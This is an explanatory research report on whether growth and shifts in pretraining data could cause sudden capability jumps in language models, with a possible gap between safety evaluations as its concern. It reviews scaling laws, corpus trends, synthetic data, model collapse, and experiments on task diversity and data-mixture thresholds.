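# Could Growing Pretraining Corpora Cause Sudden Capability Jumps in Frontier AI Models?

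## What would count as a sudden capability threshold caused by data?

A data threshold is a value of dataset size, diversity or mixture share at which a language model goes from barely having an ability to having most of it. Researchers have deliberately produced data thresholds in small neural networks. It is less clear whether the same could happen in frontier models, the most capable models of their day. This matters because developers test new models for dangerous abilities at intervals, and an ability that appears suddenly can do so between tests.

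### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 1/2 and 4.6 when p is 1/100. The average penalty over a body of text is called the next-token loss. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, to reduce this loss over an enormous corpus.

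Models gain abilities as a by-product of learning to predict text. The training code contains no instructions for arithmetic, but a model that can add will better predict what follows "348 + 271 =".

Pretraining is the longest of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all of them for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training followed, on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering. The models then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. In post-training, they imitated example answers, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and went through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes rewarded answers more likely. In mathematics, the reward can be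 based on a simple check of the final number.

Mid-training has no standard definition. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, use the word for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised text with general text. Training on the specialised text alone is usually called continued pretraining. During mid-training, the model still predicts the next token with the same loss. The main change is in the data, so mid-training is a natural place to look for effects of data on ability.

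### What a scaling law predicts

Developers plan large training runs with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many smaller runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, popularised the best-known one:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the next-token loss, N the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by finite training data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found mistakes in the original fit and re-estimated the constants from 240 of that fit's data points: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens,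 these give a loss of 1.974. Doubling the tokens lowers it to 1.957, or by less than one per cent.

This formula cannot produce a jump, because the people who chose it gave it terms that shrink smoothly and ever more slowly. It is more a convenient summary of measurements than a theory. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that it often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. Still, the loss of real models does fall smoothly over many orders of magnitude, and any claim of sudden abilities has to be reconciled with that.

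A model can gain a skill suddenly while its loss falls smoothly, because L is an average over everything the model predicts. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that any one task is a tiny part of that total, so performance on it can change fast while the total hardly moves. As an invented example, suppose that one token in 100,000 depends on three-digit addition, and that a model suddenly learns it, cutting its loss on those tokens from 3 to 0.1. The average loss drops by about 0.00003. Doubling the corpus in the example above lowered the average loss by more than five hundred times as much, so the new skill would be too small a change to notice in the loss curve.

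Real scores can behave like this. Ganguli and colleagues report that GPT-3 models with under 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Smooth improvement may even be the less common pattern. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved predictably as pretraining loss fell. The other 28 included tasks with noisy results, no trend, worsening performance or sudden breakthroughs.

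### Three ways a corpus can change

The D in the scaling law counts only tokens, but a corpus can also grow in variety by adding new languages, subjects or types of problem. Its mixture can also shift while its size stays the same, for instance towards code or synthetic data (text that a model has written or rephrased). Real corpora tend to change in size, variety and mixture at once, so it takes a controlled experiment to separate their effects.

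In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) ran an experiment on small models that had to complete patterns. Shown "cat dog dog" and then "moon sun", a model should answer "sun"; shown "cat dog cat" first, it should answer "moon". To test whether a model represented the rule itself, Li and Webb overwrote its internal signal for one rule with the signal for the other and counted how often the answer flipped. The flip rate was near 0% with 200 distinct training examples and 100% with 100,000 or more. Training on more rules had a comparable effect. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the flip rate was 5% for models trained on two rules and 95% for models trained on ten. These are toy networks on a toy task, but the results show why a token count alone is a poor description of a corpus.

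Shifts in the data mixture can be easy to overlook. Mid-training for *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, used about 600 billion tokens in three stages. The share of agentic data, which includes records of multi-step tasks and tool use, more than doubled over those stages, from 1.5% to 3.3%. Most of the other shares stayed fairly stable, so a summary of the corpus would look almost the same before and after.

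### Which jumps count

A data-driven jump is a large, fast gain in an ability, caused by a change in training data with little change in compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into training. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so training a model of fixed size on more tokens also takes more compute. If an ability improves after the corpus grows tenfold, either the extra data or the extra compute could be the cause. The GPT-3 addition result doesn't meet the definition either, because those models differed in size.

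Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report a cleaner case in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models of 410 million parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested them on the biographies. Every run used 32 billion tokens, so compute was the same. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10, 20 or 30% of the mixture, but was 80% when they made up 40%. There is no agreed number for "large" or "fast", but this jump would qualify under any sensible definition.

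Data deserves its own category because changing it breaks the link between loss and ability that forecasters rely on. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved copies of models) and found that models trained on the same data to the same loss perform about equally well on other tasks. Model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect on this relation, but changing the pretraining data shifted it substantially. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to extend conclusions from small models to large ones, also on the condition that the data stay fixed. Loss is therefore a decent guide to ability only while the corpus stays the same, and developers change the corpus with nearly every new model.

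A jump can appear between separately trained models, as in the biography experiment, or during a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined single runs of the Pythia models, a public family with many saved checkpoints. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply from one checkpoint to the next. The timing varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights. Larger models made the jump earlier on average, and some of the smaller models never made it.

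The two kinds of jump are related. If an ability appears suddenly at some point in every training run, and better data make it appear earlier, then comparing finished models will show a threshold because some runs ended before the ability appeared and others after. Li and Webb saw signs of this. They took their measurements when a model first reached 95% accuracy, but when they trained the low-variety models far beyond that point, the flip rate eventually rose sharply there too. The apparent minimum of variety therefore depended partly on how long the models were trained. The difference between the two kinds of jump matters for safety testing because testing more checkpoints could catch a jump within a run, whereas a jump between models gives no warning until the next model exists.

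The other distinction is between a jump in the model and a jump in the score. Some scores, such as those that give no credit for a nearly correct answer, can jump while the model improves steadily. A score can also jump when the model has not changed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Conversely, a model can change while its score stays flat, so a flat score is weak evidence that nothing has changed inside. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, the pattern-completing models already solved the task on new examples from the same distribution, and only the intervention on their internals revealed that they lacked the abstract rule.

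### Three claims to test

The worry about growing corpora breaks down into three claims, which need different evidence:

1. Data thresholds exist for single abilities.
2. At frontier scale, a model could cross several of them together.
3. The crossing could fall between two safety tests.

The best evidence on whether thresholds exist comes from experiments that vary one property of the data, hold model size and compute fixed, and use a continuous measure alongside accuracy. Gu and colleagues did this in the biography study and saw the same transition in validation loss, the loss on text held back from training. Many closely spaced measurements also help. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a steep but smooth curve can look like a break when it is measured with five models spread over many orders of magnitude.

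Repeated runs are just as necessary. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) partly reset a small language model 80 times and retrained it on news text with some multiple-choice exam questions mixed in. When the questions made up 5% of the data, most runs failed to produce valid answers. At 10%, the runs split into a failing group and a succeeding one. Above 20%, all 80 performed at about the level of random guessing or better, so they had at least learned the format. The chance of success rose over a range of question shares. A developer who can afford only one full-size run may therefore see a jump, or none, partly by luck.

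Joint crossing, in which several abilities pass their thresholds together, is a much stronger claim. The small experiments provide little evidence about it because each follows one narrow family of tasks. If thresholds were scattered at random, the individual jumps would mostly average out into steady overall progress, so several would need a common cause to coincide. One candidate is a component skill that many abilities depend on, such as the copying mechanism that Baherwani and colleagues found behind the repetition task. Another is a single data decision that increases coverage of many rare subjects at once. Relevant evidence would be measurements of many abilities in the same model family across successive corpora, showing whether their transitions cluster more than chance would allow. The re-examination of 46 tasks cannot settle this because it classifies each task separately as smooth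 or irregular.

The claim about timing does not require several abilities to cross their thresholds together, since one dangerous ability is enough. Evidence for it has to come from testing schedules as much as from learning curves, because what matters is how far the data can change between tests compared with the width of the threshold. If developers schedule tests by effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better methods, a brief change of data may not trigger a test. Mid-training for the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 took about a day and a half, including merging and evaluating the results, out of some 47 days of pretraining in the broad sense.

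## How are the training corpora of frontier models growing and changing?

The largest openly documented pretraining corpora grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025. In 2026, their contents have changed more than their size. Developers repeat the best text, discard much of the rest, generate trillions of new tokens with existing models, and add large amounts of data for particular skills.

### Corpus size

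Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that language datasets grow by a factor of 3.7 a year. Its list of models ends in August 2025, so the 2026 figures below come from developers' reports: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and *K2-Horizon* (2026) from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The Kimi figure comes from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025).

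| Developer and model family | Training tokens, in trillions |
|---|---|
| Meta, Llama | 2 (July 2023), 15 (April 2024), 30 (April 2025) |
| Alibaba, Qwen | 3 (November 2023), 7 (June 2024), 18 (September 2024), 36 (April 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 15 (December 2024), 33 (June 2026) |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | 15.5 (July 2025) |
| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 5.9 (2025) |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 | 25 (April 2026), 20 (June 2026) |
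| Institute of Foundation Models, K2-Horizon | 22 (November 2026) |

Alibaba's corpus grew twelvefold in seventeen months, reaching 36 trillion tokens with Qwen3. If the largest corpora had kept growing 3.7-fold a year after that, they would have exceeded 150 trillion tokens by mid-2026. None of the 2026 models in the table trained on more than 36 trillion. Bigger models also don't always train on more text. NVIDIA trained the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens and the much smaller Super on 25 trillion. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 15 trillion, while most of the smaller ones trained on 22 trillion.

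These developers all publish their methods to some degree, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models, do not publish token counts for their flagships. Epoch AI's table has no entry for any Claude or Gemini model. It lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but this is presumably an estimate, since OpenAI said only that the dataset had trillions of tokens. The levelling-off among open models may therefore not extend to frontier models.

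Token counts are also a rough measure of how much text a model was trained on. *Motif 3* (2026), which describes an open Korean model, reports a corpus of 12.5 trillion tokens. That model's tokens each cover more text than usual, and other tokenizers would split the same text into more than 15 trillion. Most counts include repeats, so training on the same trillion tokens twice counts as two trillion.

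### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Epoch AI, 2022, revised 2024) estimates the effective stock of public human text at about 400 trillion tokens, allowing for poor-quality text and some repetition. Its median projection is that developers will be using all of it by 2028.

The largest corpus in the table is about a tenth of that stock. At 3.7-fold growth a year, it would reach the limit in under two years. DeepSeek's corpus has recently grown only about 1.7-fold a year, and at that rate the largest corpus would take more than four years to reach the limit. The projected date depends heavily on whether the growth of 2023 to 2025 resumes.

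High-quality text is much scarcer than text in general. *K2-Horizon* scored 6.75 trillion tokens of web text with three automatic quality classifiers and sorted the documents into five tiers. A document needed a high score from only one classifier to reach a high tier, but the top two tiers still held only 1.9 trillion tokens, or 28% of the total.

### Repeating text

The simplest response to a shortage of new text is to train on the same text again. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to about four passes over a corpus were nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less.

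Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, studied a more extreme case, where compute is plentiful but new text is scarce. They trained models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. With this much repetition, a model can memorise its training text and get worse at predicting other text. Weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero during training, discourages memorisation. For a model with 257 million parameters, much stronger weight decay, tuned together with the other training settings, cut the loss on unseen text from 3.88 to 3.42. Xu and colleagues then added a second training task, predicting the next token with some of the earlier tokens hidden. They estimate that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

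Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in the scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues. Because the law has separate terms for model size and data, it predicts that a shortage of text raises loss by the same amount in small and large models. In the experiments, loss rose more in larger models. Xu and colleagues propose a formula in which the effect of data depends on model size, and it fits their results better. Their corpora were around 100,000 times smaller than today's largest, so the exact numbers may not apply at that scale. But if the pattern holds, a corpus that is big enough for one model may limit the performance of a larger successor.

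In practice, developers repeat some sources far more than others. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) list the number of passes over each source used to train their model, Soofi S, in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. In the first phase of training, they planned two to six passes over the best web text and over rephrased web text, and dropped the medium-quality web text. High-quality German was so scarce that they planned 8.4 passes over one German collection, about twice the number at which Muennighoff and colleagues found repeated data nearly as useful as new data. Overall, about 16 trillion tokens of source text became a pool of 23 trillion.

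### Writing new text with models

Synthetic data now make up a large part of some corpora. In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage reports generating 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens for a corpus of 19.7 trillion. The synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases of training. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the *K2-Horizon* corpus are synthetic, and nearly 17% of the corpus consists of worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The developers had two open models solve about 250 million math problems, which produced some 1.2 trillion tokens of these solutions.

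They did not check most of those answers. They argue that a language model learns from every token, so a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain thousands of tokens of sound notation and valid steps. They worried more about repetition, because a model asked for millions of documents tends to write the same few over and over. To avoid this, they randomly varied features of the prompts, which gave tens of billions of distinct prompts for programming tasks alone. They then checked the output for repetition with a compression program, since repetitive text compresses better.

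The benefit of synthetic text depends on its kind and its share of the training data. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared more than 1,000 training runs in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds natural text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than natural text, and the best share of rephrased text in the mixture settled at around 30%. Models trained only on textbook-style synthetic text did notably worse on many kinds of text.

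NVIDIA also tested narrower additions. In one experiment reported in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it took a 30-billion-parameter model already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, using a mixture that included legal datasets, many of them synthetic. Average accuracy on more than 100 legal tasks rose from 64.6% to 74.7%, although the extra tokens were less than 1% of those the model had already seen. In a similar test, synthetic questions based on Wikipedia raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test of facts from 40% to 50%.

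In a third experiment, the researchers generated questions modelled on the training examples of many public benchmarks. Accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 30.8% to 41.9%, while accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, rose only from 64.8% to 66.6%. These results are harder to interpret because some of the gain may reflect practice with the format of such tests.

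For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA also directly varied the share of one block, text in Indian languages, in runs of 200 billion tokens. A 10% share brought substantial gains, and larger shares added progressively less. These results don't rule out a threshold at a much lower share.

### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained several generations of successors, each on text written by the model before it. Errors accumulated, and rare content disappeared first. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the damage was minor.

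Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, traced model collapse to discarding old data. When they added each model generation's output to the natural text instead of replacing that text, the models did not collapse. Kang and colleagues found that training on rephrased text caused no decline at the scales they studied, but training on textbook-style text produced some of the patterns that the theory of model collapse predicts.

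Current practice is closer to the second experiment than to the first. Developers keep trillions of tokens of natural text, and much of their synthetic text comes from models other than the one in training. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Korean company SK Telecom generated synthetic text with stronger open models as well as its own. Developers still take the risk of model collapse seriously. DeepSeek cites it as the reason for removing mass-produced and templated web pages from its corpus.

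Model collapse would tend to make sudden gains in ability less likely, because the corpus loses rare content, including the examples that rare skills depend on. Deliberately generating synthetic data can have the opposite effect, since a developer can turn a few thousand examples of a rare skill into billions of tokens.

### Growth in chosen blocks

Unlike a larger web crawl, which adds a little of almost everything, a synthetic pipeline or specialist collection adds a lot of one kind of data. The *K2-Horizon* team attributes its largest gains to new and diverse data, mostly synthetic, and found that finely adjusting the proportions mattered less. SK Telecom substantially raised the share of software engineering and agentic data for A.X K2. NVIDIA made synthetic collections for programming concepts, formal logic and economics for *Nemotron 3 Super*, then added the legal and factual collections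 for Ultra.

This kind of growth doesn't make a corpus more varied in every respect. The corpus in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) has fifteen categories of data, and the Ultra corpus, six months later, has nineteen. But the multilingual category shrank from nineteen languages to eleven.

New blocks of data can also spread quickly between developers. NVIDIA publishes many of its datasets, and they make up about 70% of the *Motif 3* corpus. Soofi S also relies heavily on them. If one of these blocks took a model past a data threshold, models from several other developers could cross it too within months.

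Droste and colleagues give an unusually complete account of such a mixture. Soofi S trained on about 20 trillion tokens in its first phase and 6.6 trillion in its second. The mixtures were as follows:

| Category | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| English web text | 50.3% | 36.4% |
| Code | 14.6% | 16.4% |
| Reasoning | 10.4% | 11.8% |
| Academic text and Wikipedia | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| German | 7.2% | 15.3% |
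| Mathematics | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| Instructions with example answers | 3.5% | 8.5% |

The proportions stayed constant within each phase, so the whole shift happened at one point in training, when the shares of German text and of instructions with example answers both more than doubled. A developer can choose when in a run to make such a change.

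## What happens in small experiments when the number of training tasks grows?

A small network that trains on a few distinct tasks tends to memorise them. With enough distinct tasks, it learns a general method that also works on new ones, even if the total amount of training stays the same. This change is fairly gradual in the best-studied case, although researchers often call it a phase transition. It is uncertain how much of this applies to ordinary text.

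Most of the evidence concerns in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. A chatbot does this when a user shows it three addresses in a new format and asks it to convert a fourth.

### Learning a formula from examples

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks simple enough that the best possible predictions are known. Each task is a hidden list of eight coefficients. The model sees up to 16 examples, each with eight input numbers and a result. The result is found by multiplying each input by its coefficient, adding the products, and then adding random noise. With only two coefficients, 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 1 would give 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 before noise is added. The model must predict the result for each new set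 of inputs.

The researchers drew M lists of coefficients at random and generated all the training data from them. They then compared the trained transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with two ideal predictors:

- **The memoriser** knows the M training tasks and nothing else. It gives each task a weight proportional to exp(−S/2σ²), where S is the sum of that task's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. Its prediction is the weighted average over all M tasks. The noise variance was 0.25, so an extra squared error of 1 cuts a task's weight to about a seventh.
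- **Ridge regression** knows no particular tasks. It chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors plus σ² times the sum of the squared coefficients. This is the best possible method when the task could be any list drawn from the same random distribution.

On the training tasks, no predictor does better on average than the memoriser. But it does badly on new tasks when M is small, because it can only mix the tasks it has stored.

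In the main comparison, every transformer trained on 128 million sequences of examples, regardless of the number of tasks (M). Increasing M therefore reduced the number of sequences per task without changing compute.

| Training tasks (M) | Sequences per task | Performance on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4 million | Same as the memoriser |
| 1,024 | 125,000 | Better than the memoriser, worse than ridge regression |
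| 32,768 | 3,900 | Same as ridge regression |

The transformer stayed close to the memoriser up to about 64 tasks and then moved smoothly towards ridge regression. The improvement took a roughly 500-fold increase in the number of tasks, so a plot of the error shows no jump.

Raventós and colleagues used a different test to find their threshold. They kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on two or four times as many sequences. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, the extra data moved the transformer towards the memoriser and away from ridge regression. With 32,768 or more, it moved the transformer closer to ridge regression. Somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more data from the same tasks stopped harming performance on new tasks and started improving it.

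More data per task makes the transition steeper. Raventós and colleagues infer that it would become a true jump with unlimited data per task. At the training lengths they used, the transition was still too gradual to count as a data threshold.

The number of tasks required also depended on the model. A smaller transformer's threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making it wider or deeper raised the threshold. Widening the larger transformer did not change its threshold. If this pattern held in other settings, a bigger model could need a more varied corpus before it stopped memorising, at least up to some size. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

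*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same basic shift in several toy settings, including one about drawing balls from urns.

### How many tasks are enough?

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived the transition mathematically for a simplified transformer. The key quantity is κ = k/d, where k is the number of training tasks and d is the number of coefficients in each task. They measured generalisation as the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. For very large d, long prompts and plentiful training data, this gap is

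(1 − κ) × (1 + cρ/(1 + ρ)) when κ is below 1, and 0 when κ is above 1.

Here ρ is the noise variance, and c depends on the amount of training data relative to the length of the prompts. With 100 coefficients, the gap is half its original size at 50 tasks, a tenth at 90 tasks, and zero at 100 tasks.

This happens because each task is a direction in a space of d dimensions, and k tasks can cover at most k of those dimensions. With 60 tasks in 100 dimensions, at least 40 dimensions never appear in training, so the model cannot learn to handle them.

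The gap shrinks steadily to zero at the phase transition, κ = 1, and stays there. The curve's slope changes sharply at that point, but under this formula the ability itself does not appear suddenly.

The theory also predicts a transition at κ = 1, which means eight tasks when there are eight coefficients, but Raventós and colleagues found a threshold about 2,000 to 4,000 times higher. One likely reason is that the simplified model makes its predictions with a single matrix, which can record the overall pattern of the tasks but cannot store thousands of them separately. A full transformer can, so its transition involves a shift away from memorising. Lu and colleagues also assumed repeated training on a fixed dataset, whereas Raventós and colleagues generated new sequences throughout training.

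The theory more accurately predicts how the number of tasks needed grows with the number of coefficients. Raventós and colleagues found thresholds of roughly 16,000, 33,000 and 66,000 tasks for 8, 16 and 32 coefficients, which matches the proportional growth in the theory. A model that only memorised its training tasks would need exponentially more of them as the number of coefficients rose.

### Which tasks are they?

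Both studies drew training tasks evenly from all directions, but real tasks are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, removed this assumption. The transition still occurs, but at the point where the number of training tasks equals the number of dimensions in which they vary. If they vary in only 50 of 100 dimensions, it occurs at 50 tasks.

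The transition happens at the same point for any set of test tasks, but how much the model benefits depends on the test tasks. In the example with 50 dimensions, a model past the transition can solve new tasks within those dimensions, but its error in the other 50 stays high however many more tasks of the same kind it trains on. When training and test tasks are poorly matched, adding training tasks can increase the error. Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer, and ranking the test sets by their measure of mismatch gave almost the same order as ranking them by the transformer's error.

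*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) varied the number of training tasks and their spread independently across 480 models. The number ranged from 4 to 2,048, and the spread ranged from a narrow cone of directions to all directions. Some models failed on all new tasks, some succeeded only on new tasks from the same cone, and some succeeded on new tasks from any direction. Models succeeded in all directions only when the training tasks were both numerous enough and spread widely enough.

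### Why memorising stops paying

Memorising always remains the best strategy for the training tasks themselves. What changes as M grows is which strategy the model learns first:

1. The advantage of memorising shrinks. With few tasks, one or two examples are enough to identify the right one. With many, a lot of stored tasks fit the examples about equally well, and their average is close to the answer from ridge regression.
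2. Memorising takes longer, because there is more to store and each task appears less often.
3. The general method does not take longer, because every sequence gives practice in it, whichever task the sequence comes from.
4. Beyond some number of tasks, the general method therefore comes first. It removes most of the error, which leaves little pressure to memorise.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, measured this race in a simpler task. They gave a small transformer 100 labelled items, followed by one of them again without its label. The transformer could supply the missing label by looking it up in the prompt or by recalling it from training. It memorised the labels when the training set had far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to look them up when the set had far more.

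Memorisation time grew as the number of items to the power 0.7, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. The part of the network that memorises could store at least 50,000 items, so the transformer began to generalise well before it ran out of room. Near the threshold, some random seeds led to memorising and others to looking up, with little in between. Nguyen and Reddy trace this to the starting weights, which have an exponential effect on how long the look-up method takes to appear.

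It is less clear whether a model past the threshold would eventually memorise with enough training. When Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for four times as many steps, the threshold did not move. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that, in its setting, the time to memorise grows without limit as the number of tasks approaches about 7,000, and suggests that models never memorise beyond that point. A theoretical paper, *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), similarly finds that error on new tasks rises during training when tasks are few and falls steadily when they are many.

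### Tests closer to language

*Only-IF* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) found a much steeper transition in a task that resembles following instructions. Small language models had to apply a given rule to a string, such as using "replace ab with xyz" to turn "cabd" into "cxyzd". Every model trained on one million examples. Models that saw fewer than 300 different rules never learned to apply new ones, while models that saw more than 1,000 did so reliably. The experiment measured accuracy, which can make a transition look sharper than it is, but this transition spanned only a threefold range, compared with a 500-fold range in the regression experiment.

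Zhang and colleagues then further trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 50,000 algebra examples. The model got better at applying unfamiliar rules when the same number of examples covered more distinct algebraic rules. They report no threshold in this case. A pretrained model can already do some algebra and follow some instructions, which may be why the improvement was less abrupt.

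Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran the closest test on pretraining text in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*. They trained Korean language models with 1.3 billion parameters on either 27 billion or 54 billion tokens of blog text, repeating the text so that both models processed about 150 billion tokens. On a reading test with four examples in the prompt, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 11% with the smaller corpus to 49% with the larger one. A score that gives partial credit also rose, from 23 to 68, so strict marking does not explain the jump. Using 150 billion distinct tokens added less than two more points.

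This result fits the definition of a data-driven jump, although the reading test used only one randomly chosen set of prompt examples. The jump also did not extend to every task. Accuracy in classifying film reviews rose only from 80% to 83%, and translation from Korean to English got slightly worse.

It is harder to say that the number of tasks caused the jump, because the larger blog corpus also had more distinct text of every kind, and that text was repeated fewer times during training. Other comparisons suggest that content matters as well as size, though nobody counted the tasks in any of the corpora. Training on a question-and-answer corpus or an encyclopedia alone did not produce in-context learning, but training on both did. Shin and colleagues got poor results, however, from combining two much larger corpora, one of news and one of community posts.

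### What should carry over to a web corpus

Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a web corpus. In the regression experiment, a task is a list of coefficients and its dimension is known. In ordinary text, we can't say whether two legal questions are two tasks or two examples of one, so we can't calculate κ. Tasks also appeared equally often in the regression experiment, but they don't in ordinary text. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* found that a strongly skewed distribution can make a small transformer revert to memorising. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the numerical thresholds about how large or varied a frontier corpus has to be.

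A web corpus also contains many families of tasks, and learning one can help with another. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, trained transformers on up to six families, including linear regression and a puzzle in which two of ten inputs determine the answer. A model trained only on linear regression took 35,600 steps to begin improving quickly, and one trained only on the puzzle did not begin to do so within a million. When all six families shared the same training budget, the model began improving quickly on each of them between steps 1,900 and 3,200.

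This is rare evidence that several abilities can appear at almost the same time. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a structure that the task families share, which the model learns faster when trained on a mixture of them. One other task, based on randomly generated grammars, helped the model learn the others but did not benefit from them. A frontier model has probably already learned the most widely shared structures, so adding one more task family to its corpus should have a smaller effect.

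The part of the finding most likely to carry over to frontier models is that distinct tasks and repeated examples have different effects. At the same compute, training on a wider range of problems can lead a model to learn a general method instead of memorising, but only for the kinds of problem in that range. Models have been able to learn from examples in a prompt since GPT-3, so any future thresholds probably involve narrower skills, for which the web has few distinct problems.

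Ordinary corpus growth would add such problems slowly, but synthetic data can add them all at once. If a developer generated millions of distinct problems for a skill that has only a few hundred on the web, even a transition as wide as the one in the regression experiment could occur entirely between one model and the next.

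## Can a small change in the data mixture decide whether something is learned at all?

A small change in the data mixture can decide whether a small model learns something. When Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text at a ratio of 30%, a 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing from the biographies, despite having processed nearly ten billion tokens of them. Raising the ratio to 40% increased recall to about 80%.

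Gu and colleagues attribute this to competition for space in the model. From this they derive a formula for how often a fact must appear in the training data before a model of a given size will learn it. The formula has some unexpected consequences for growing corpora.

### The biography experiment

The researchers invented a population of people, gave each one random details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and used sentence templates to turn the details into short biographies. Because the details were random, a model could not work them out from anything else it had learned, so it had to store them. The models used the Pythia architecture and had between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tested whether each model could correctly complete sentences about the people.

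Whether a model learned the biographies depended on two thresholds. For a model of fixed size, the biographies had to exceed a certain share of the mixture, and for a fixed share, the model had to exceed a certain size. Models below the critical size recalled very few of the biographies, while larger ones recalled most of them. A mixture that teaches a small model almost nothing may therefore work well in a large one, which is a problem for developers who choose mixtures using small trial runs.

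Longer training did little to make up for a low share of biographies. At a mixing ratio of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter model for four times as long and a 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, and both still recalled very little. In the longer run, the 410-million-parameter model was trained on about 26 billion tokens of biographies, twice as many as the successful model at 40%. It encountered each biography more often but failed because biographies were too small a share of its training. Below the threshold, learning may still be possible in principle, but the training time required grows at least exponentially with the inverse of the share.

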